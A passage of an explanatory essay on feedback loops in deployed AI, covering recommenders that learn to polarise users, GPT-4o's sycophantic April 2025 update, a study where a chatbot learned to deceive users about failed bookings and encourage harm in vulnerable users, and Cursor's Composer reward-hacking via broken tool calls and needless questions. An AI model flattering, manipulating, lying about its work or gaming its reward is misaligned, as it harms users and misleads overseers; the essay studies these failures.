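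The simulation has five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and an agent that makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Posts from the opposing side gradually make users more partisan, up to a maximum click probability of 75%.

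Showing this user only left-wing posts yields an expected $30 \times 0.4 = 12$ clicks. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise the user's probability of clicking on such posts to its maximum of 0.75, showing only right-wing posts would yield $10 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.75 = 16$. The agent would lose about three clicks over the first ten posts and gain seven over the remaining twenty.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained an agent by Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, and evaluated it over 10,000 episodes per user. The agent learned this kind of strategy for every user except the centrist. It first showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts to identify them, then mostly right-wing posts to polarise them, and then the left-wing posts they had become more likely to click.

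The agent discovered the strategy, but it relied on a polarisation rule that the researchers had written. They based the rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's opinions, and they acknowledge that it is greatly simplified. If opposing posts made people more moderate, the strategy would fail and the agent might not find another. The researchers also chose simple Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep networks used at industrial scale might have settled on a harmless one. The result shows that a sufficiently good learner would adopt this strategy given this reward and rule, but not that YouTube's or Kuaishou's recommender has done so.

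### A short horizon may not be enough

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that designing a recommender to optimise only for immediate results can fail as a precaution. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, for example by changing who uses a news site or what those people like.

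In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it makes the next round a full point worse. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, while always defecting earns −0.5. The researchers set $\gamma = 0$, so the agent should ignore the next round and defect.

Ordinary training produced defection, as intended. Adding population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth, often led agents in large populations to cooperate. Each learner still optimised only its immediate reward, but a learner whose earlier moves had improved its current situation scored better and was less likely to be replaced. Even without this selection, Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because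 the agent's habits made its past and present moves correlate.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a simple news service. Showing readers a topic raised their interest in it, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. The recommender was a small supervised model that predicted clicks. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to a single type of reader after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak models may look safe only because they predict poorly.

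The study also tested a remedy, rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

The simulation was designed to include drift, so the finding concerns only how much the training method increased it. The finding is relevant to real platforms because they also select among algorithms. A company that runs two recommenders for three months and keeps the one with more return visits may be selecting for influence on viewers, even if both recommenders predict only the next click.

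### Penalising the change

Another approach keeps the long horizon and penalises the agent for shifting people's preferences too far. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) tested this with simulated users. It scored the same recommendations by the preferences users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives the results for agents trained with full knowledge of how the simulated users behave.

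| Preferences used to score the recommendations | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the recommender produced | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised recommender does very well by its own results but is worthless by the preferences users had before they encountered it. The penalty reduces the engagement that a platform would measure by about 30%. With agents trained on an estimated model of the users instead, the reduction was about 14%, and the score based on users' initial preferences still rose from −1.24 to 5.61.

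The penalised agent was trained to do well by these other standards, which partly explains its better scores on them. The more interesting result is that an estimated model was good enough to train it. A real platform would have to estimate how its viewers would have changed without its recommendations, and it would have no true answer to check that estimate against.

It would also have to decide which changes to penalise. Somebody who finds a guitar lesson by chance and practises for a year now enjoys videos that would have bored them at the start. The recommender served them badly if it is judged by their initial preferences. Random recommendations are also a questionable standard, because few people discover what they love from a random feed. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the opposite case, in which a user becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own, but the recommender still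 does not recommend political videos because its model of the user is outdated.

Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with a change isn't fully reliable, because successful manipulation may leave them content. Asking beforehand is also unreliable when they can't yet appreciate what they would come to value. One could instead ask whether they would endorse how they were changed if they understood it. Most people would accept an app suggesting a lesson that they then liked, but few would accept it showing them posts they hated so that they would click more on posts from the other side. A designer could at least rule out strategies like the second without a full theory of preferences.

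### What happens in real feeds

Simulated users respond according to a rule that a researcher wrote. Experiments on real feeds avoid this, but they have so far studied a different question. The main ones compare ranking by engagement with some other way of ordering posts. Gilbert and colleagues cite press investigations into radicalisation on YouTube as a warning about reinforcement learning, but note that social media sites at the time mostly used static models fitted to watch histories.

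*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the ranked timelines of about 800 Twitter users in early 2023 with the chronological timelines they would otherwise have seen. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline. Users somewhat preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but not its political ones. This is direct evidence that what people click on and reply to can differ from what they say they want. The study doesn't show that seeing these tweets changed users.

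Guess and colleagues (2023) did test for such changes in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* During the 2020 American election, they moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

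Two experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Users' feelings towards the opposing party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer of these posts, and cooled by about the same amount when they saw more.

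Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and made some political opinions more conservative, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped.

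That asymmetry may explain part of the disagreement with the Facebook study, which only took people off the algorithm. If years of ranking had already shaped whom they followed and what they believed, three months without it might not undo the effect. Switching to a chronological feed also changes many things at once, and the effect of less incivility may offset that of more political content. Piccardi and colleagues instead altered one kind of post and measured the attitude it was most likely to affect. The platforms had different users and owners, and Facebook was running emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election. All these experiments changed only some individuals' feeds and left the rest of the platform the same, so they don't capture the effects of creators adapting to the ranking.

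None of these studies compared an agent that plans with a model that predicts the next click. In a direct test, researchers would give both systems the same reward, vary only the horizon, and ask viewers before, during and after what they wanted to watch and what they thought of the time they had spent. YouTube's SlateQ trial had most of this design in 2019. It changed the horizon and kept the network and inputs the same, but Ie and colleagues reported engagement rather than viewers' own assessments.

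## A ChatGPT update trained partly on users' ratings

Even when a company asks people what they think of its system, their answers can mislead it. ChatGPT users can give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, partly on these ratings, and finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

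Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users too much or flattering them. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

### How the reward changed

OpenAI trains each update in stages. It takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text, fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning, with a score for each answer as the reward. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI has not given the formula, but a simple version would be a weighted sum:

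$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r_i$ the score from signal $i$ and $w_i$ its weight.

Suppose a frank answer to the café question scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to approval would look harmless in separate tests, but together they would put the flattering answer ahead.

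OpenAI's April update changed how it used feedback, how the chatbot remembered past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

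Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report a simpler cause: the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The new signal, introduced in April, can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the late-March version that OpenAI went back to as sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI's first statement suggests that it already used clicks in some form, so clicks may have contributed to the flattery in both versions. To measure the new signal's effect, OpenAI would have to retrain the April update without it and compare the two, but neither of its accounts reports such a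 test.

### The tests before launch

OpenAI's offline tests, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as personality, generally looked good. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might do. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of the April version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

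The warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive response, a decision it now calls wrong.

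The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both measured users' approval. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-up ratings, a test that counts those ratings will show an improvement, however the model earns them.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The behavioural loop had completed only one cycle, from users' ratings to a changed model, so the case is not evidence of what further cycles would have done.

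### What a click leaves out

A rating records what a user thinks of an answer just after reading it. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister, and ChatGPT tells her that she is right and should stop putting up with such treatment. She clicks thumbs up and sends her sister an angry message. A month later the sisters are no longer speaking, but the rating is still positive. A person with a delusion may likewise give a high rating to an answer that seems to confirm they have made a great discovery.

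Optimising over a longer horizon doesn't solve this if OpenAI doesn't record the harm. In its first statement, the company promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. But HH also did well on daily return visits, so a reward that counted them would have favoured it even more. A return visit may be a sign of dependence, as with Kuaishou's viewers.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show what the April update did, because it was live for only a few days, while the reported conversations ran through the spring and summer and involved other versions. They also can't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway.

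OpenAI writes that people had meanwhile come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had even a year earlier, and that such advice had not been a primary focus. Its only explanation is that AI and society "have co-evolved". If the chatbot's growing skill or friendliness drew people into these conversations, the change fits the white paper's definition of exogenous feedback, because people responded to the deployed system in a way its designers had not planned for.

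### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings by making them the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the users' positive and negative ratings, then ran it with more users.

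Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or turn violent. In a booking task, the software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

In the first therapy experiments, every simulated user rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore made most users give good ratings only for sound advice. The model also read a short description of each user, which might suggest they were gullible and dependent on the chatbot, or independent. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. It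 did so even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

An invented example shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose independent users give sound advice an average rating of 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users give them 0.3 and 0.9. Sound advice for everybody earns

$$0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.3 = 0.790$$

and encouragement only for the vulnerable users earns

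$$0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.802.$$

Average approval rises by barely one point, and 98% of users notice no change. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

Standard tests did not detect the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity matched those of the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

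Williams and colleagues got similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters. They rewarded the models over only one or two turns of conversation, so the manipulation did not require a long horizon. But real users might rate manipulative answers differently, and a company's other reward signals might outweigh the ratings, as OpenAI's primary signal apparently did before the April update.

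### Choosing replies for engagement

Chai Research ran an experiment with real users of its app, which offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a second, smaller model on past conversations to predict how users would react to a reply. The main chatbot, whose weights they left unchanged, wrote four possible replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

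Choosing among several draft replies with a scoring model can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal without any retraining. Suppose the app generates four independent drafts, each with a 30% chance of flattering the user, and the model always scores flattering replies highest. The app will then send a flattering reply $1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$ of the time.

Irvine and colleagues tested three versions of the scoring model on new users for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a scoring model.

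| The scoring model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The first version produced much longer conversations than the second but kept fewer users, so a chatbot can do better on one measure of engagement and worse on another. Irvine and colleagues did not measure users' wellbeing or how much the chatbots flattered them. They hoped to later retrain the chatbot and the scoring model alternately on new conversations, which would fully close the behavioural loop.

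### What agreement does to people

The April update was an extreme case of sycophancy, which is common in language models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including an earlier version of GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where the forum had judged the poster at fault.

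In one experiment from a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the person's actions as either justified (the agreeable version) or unjustified. Compared with the other group, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right afterwards and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. A company that relied on ratings and return visits would have chosen the agreeable version.

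These differences may overstate the harm of agreement, because some of the effect may come from the comparison model telling people they were wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot as the comparison instead. In an additional study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

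*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found that an ordinary chatbot moderated people's initial leanings, compared with a control group, while a more sycophantic one had no clear effect. This suggests that a sycophantic assistant does harm partly by failing to push back as an ordinary one would.

The main study by Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, mostly involving an action that might be unwise. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic chatbot came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring its advice to that of friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). They did not spend less time with other people, and the researchers found no difference in how the chatbots affected emotional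 wellbeing. The effects were small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether they would grow or fade.

Evidence on dependence is harder to interpret. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot people were assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use their chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

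Users may lower a chatbot's ratings for disagreement more than they raise them for extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed their opinions with a chatbot gave an objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic version 4.47. The ordinary chatbot's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic versions, so training on such ratings would mainly teach a model not to disagree.

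### Could ratings drive assistants apart politically?

The users discussed so far all rated the same model. If people choose assistants that suit their politics, and each company trains on its own users' ratings, the assistants might become more politically different and attract audiences that differ even more. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, drawing on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. In that experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

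To test the effect of ratings, the researchers trained pairs of identical open models on feedback simulated from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions and answers. One model in each pair learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse. The researchers then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ strongly.

The two Qwen2.5-1.5B models gave different answers to 40.9% of these questions, compared with 20.6% for the GPT-OSS-20B models and 12.1% for the Mistral-7B models. In all five runs with each kind of model, the average difference was in the expected political direction. With gentler training, the Qwen models disagreed on only 3.1% of questions and the Mistral models on 3.8%. The experiment did not include pairs trained separately on identical feedback, so random variation in training may explain some of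 the disagreement, but not its consistent direction.

Whether the gap keeps growing depends on several forces, which a simplified model can show. Put two assistants at positions $x$ and $-x$ on a political scale, and suppose each attracts an audience whose average position is $s$ times as far from the centre as its own. With each update, an assistant moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its audience, while the company's other training pulls it a fraction $\lambda$ of the way back to the centre. Its new distance from the centre is

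$$x' = x\,[1 + \eta(s-1) - \lambda],$$

which grows if $\eta(s-1) > \lambda$. With $s = 3$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the distance grows by 10% per update if $\lambda = 0.1$ and shrinks by 10% if $\lambda = 0.3$.

Törnberg and colleagues' fuller simulation, with 5,000 users and four assistants, also had such a threshold. The available data are compatible with either outcome. The choice experiment can't show whether people react strongly to small political differences between assistants or weakly to large ones.

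When both models learned from the whole population instead of separate audiences, their disagreement fell from 31.9% of questions to 3.8%, in a single series of runs with a very small model. Rival companies would have to share data or standards to pool feedback this way. Pooling also would not prevent sycophancy, because Democrats and Republicans may both like an assistant that agrees with them. When the researchers trained one Mistral model on feedback from both parties and included each user's affiliation in its input, it gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19–24% of questions.

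The study therefore supports the claim that politically one-sided feedback can make models diverge. It used synthetic ratings, multiple-choice questions and a deliberately skewed audience. Törnberg and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the resulting differences and choose assistants accordingly. They present the study as a test of a possible mechanism, not as an estimate of how commercial assistants are changing.

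### Why companies still need ratings, and what might fix them

Dropping user feedback would remove a useful source of information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. Its own tests missed the April update's faults, which users exposed within days. Users can also explain the danger. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 9% of the online discussions it examined raised serious concerns, such as the possibility that constant validation might lead people to cut off relationships. Other users valued the same supportive manner as an accessible form of therapy.

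Low ratings may be more useful than high ones. On Chai's app, 84% of ratings gave the maximum of four stars. A scoring model built to favour four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Models built to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened them by 9–10%. Conversation length is still a measure of engagement, but the result suggests that developers could use ratings to find failures without training the chatbot to win users' approval.

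They could also ask people how sycophantic a chatbot is. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. An A/B test that included such questions might have caught HH. But the chatbots in that study were designed to differ, and subtler flattery may be harder to spot. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

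Cheng and colleagues found that neither a more neutral tone nor telling people that an AI had written the answer reduced the effect of sycophancy on their judgement. Offering a choice of personalities, which OpenAI promised after the rollback, may not help much either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

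OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B test results look good. Neither of its two accounts includes a measurement of how much these changes help. GPT-5, the default model OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating. Outside psychiatrists judged it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

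Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

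## A coding assistant updated every few hours

OpenAI's April update was a single cycle of training on users' ratings. Cursor, an AI coding assistant, can go through several cycles in a day. Its maker, also called Cursor, uses online reinforcement learning, which means that it updates the deployed system's policy from live use. We know the behavioural loop exists because the company built it on purpose and described it in public. Almost all the evidence about the loop's effects also comes from the company.

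### When to suggest nothing

Cursor's earlier system of this kind, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer sees the prediction on the screen and either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. The model runs every time somebody types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains Tab to make fewer unwanted suggestions.

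In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore stay silent when it can't tell what the programmer wants. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of further edits elsewhere in the code.

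As in YouTube's recommender, training makes well-rewarded suggestions more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $R(s,a)$ is the reward for suggestion $a$ in situation $s$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$. The formula holds only if the suggestions come from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. Once the weights change, the old records come from a different policy. YouTube's engineers reweighted old records to correct for this, whereas Cursor releases the new model and collects fresh ones, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round in 2025.

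Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and users would still accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70. Programmers would get about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions.

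However, acceptance is an incomplete measure of usefulness. GitHub optimised its rival assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, according to GitHub's *The road to better completions*.

### From a session to a new version

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described the same approach for Composer, a language-model agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands at a user's request. Any such agent has control feedback within a session, and Cursor added a behavioural loop across sessions.

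The editor records how people respond to Composer's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from sessions with the current version and turns them into rewards. A training program then adjusts the model's weights to produce a candidate for release. Cursor runs several sets of tests on the candidate, including CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' sessions. If the candidate shows no significant decline, Cursor releases it to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for them. The process takes about five hours.

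Cursor does most of its training in simulation. It could do all of it there, but a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gives another reason to train outside simulation. The model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and it behaves differently there.

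Live training has drawbacks too. A simulator can give the model the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, but with a live user the model gets only one attempt. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided some of the computing infrastructure, points out in the same interview that a strange output in live training reaches a customer, whereas in simulation it just wastes computer time. Composer also has to be good before live training starts, because people won't use a bad assistant long enough for it to learn from them.

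Cassano declined to describe the reward beyond saying that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about an output. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, say more about how the company judges live tests of the software around its models. One measure, the Keep Rate, is the fraction of the agent's code changes still present after fixed intervals. For another, a language model reads the user's next message and counts moving on to the next feature as a good sign and pasting in an error report as a bad one.

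The company's own figures for live training of Composer 1.5 use similar measures:

| Measure in Cursor's live test | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no number of users, length of test or margin of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are. If the secret reward resembles the first two measures, the test is also as circular as OpenAI's A/B test for the April update.

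### Two ways around a bad score

Composer learned to exploit gaps in its reward at least twice. To read a file or run a command, the agent has to write a correctly formatted request, known as a tool call. Cursor discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, which looks like ordinary data cleaning but created one of the gaps. Composer then began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

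Suppose the reward is +1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing some difficult task. An honest attempt then has an average reward of $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. A broken tool call removed the example from the data, which has the same effect as a reward of zero. Nothing rewarded broken calls directly, but each penalised failure made honest attempts less likely and the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples, since a broken call with a reward of −1 is worse than an honest attempt with any chance of success.

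Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed this. Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when a model's tool-call errors rise well above their usual rate, which would be one way to catch it.

The other gap concerned clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question instead. This is sometimes the right thing to do, since an assistant asked to "delete the old accounts" should find out which accounts count as old, but Composer also asked when it didn't need to.

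The arithmetic resembles Tab's. If the reward is +1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question, asking beats editing whenever the chance of a good edit is below 50%. Tab was deliberately given zero reward for doing nothing because nobody had asked for a suggestion, but a Composer user has asked for the work. In my example, the agent would still edit when it was fairly confident, but Jackson and colleagues report that a quirk in the real reward meant the incentive to ask instead of edit never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen precipitously. They caught the fall through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate steadied, though they haven't published the new formula. One possible fix is a small penalty for each question. With a penalty of 0.3, asking would be better than editing only when the chance of a good edit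 was below 35%.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to sustain, because real users object to behaviour that a benchmark would let through. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. I think these two cases count against relying on that. The hacks worked because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users may well have been annoyed by a broken call, but Cursor had discarded that example. The engineers noticed the problem with the questions by watching how often Composer edited code; if they had looked only at the reward, they would have thought training was going well.

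### 144 versions in a month

A five-hour update cycle works well for fixing faults that appear quickly. Most sessions are short, and Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a version released at noon asks too many questions, engineers could see the editing rate drop that afternoon and release a retrained version by night. A company with slow releases can restore its previous model quickly, as OpenAI did in April, but may wait weeks for a repaired one.

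For slow faults the short interval is a problem. If a harm takes time $D$ to appear and the company releases a version every $U$ hours, the number of versions released in the meantime is

$$N = \frac{D}{U} = \frac{30 \times 24}{5} = 144$$

for a harm that takes 30 days and releases at Cursor's fastest pace. With good records, the company could look up which version wrote a particular faulty line. But the fault may come from a line that version 12 wrote and a change by version 90 that assumed the line did something else. It is harder still to find out when a bad habit began, since neighbouring versions are nearly the same.

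Suppose Composer leaves out a necessary error check in 2% of its edits, and each update raises that rate by a hundredth of its current value. The next version leaves the check out in 2.02% of edits. Cursor would need to examine nearly 8 million edits from each version to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. After 144 updates, the rate is 8.4%, and Cursor would need only about 200 edits each from that version and the original to detect the difference.

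Jackson and colleagues say the tests before release check that a candidate isn't worse than the previous version. A long run of small declines could pass every check. The company could guard against this by leaving a random group of users on an unchanged version for a month or more and comparing their code with everyone else's. Kuaishou's 100-day test shows that such comparisons are possible on a live product, though they would detect only the faults that somebody thought to measure.

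Going back to last month's model would also undo the good updates since then, and it would not change the code already running in customers' programs. Engineers would therefore need a record of each change to the reward and what followed, the kind of documentation Gilbert and colleagues propose.

Cassano expects that Cursor will have to lengthen the interval between releases as agents take on longer tasks, because the company must wait for a task to end before it can score the result. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on these tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Even at one release every ten hours, Cursor would still release 72 versions a month. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring models tailored to particular organisations. Ten such models updated every five hours would mean 1,440 versions a month, each with fewer users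 to reveal its faults.

### What nobody outside has measured

I know of no independent measurement of what live training did to Composer. Outside comparisons such as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, which compares Composer 2.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, test how well a finished model solves tasks, so they can't separate the effect of live updates from that of all the earlier training. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* also discloses that training for that later model accidentally included an old snapshot of the company's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench.

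There is less evidence about slow effects. An edit may stay in a codebase because it is good, or because nobody has looked at it again. A login page with a security hole can appear to work for months, giving the programmer no reason to complain. If a programmer stops reading Composer's code closely after relying on it for six months, she may undo fewer edits and send fewer unhappy messages, so the reward would rise although the code is no better. This would be exogenous feedback, as when the household got used to 22 degrees. Cursor has published no measurements of users' skill or long-term code quality, so this effect remains hypothetical.

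The reported harm is modest. Some users got broken tool calls or were asked needless questions, but Jackson and colleagues don't say how many users were affected or for how long.

### What users agreed to

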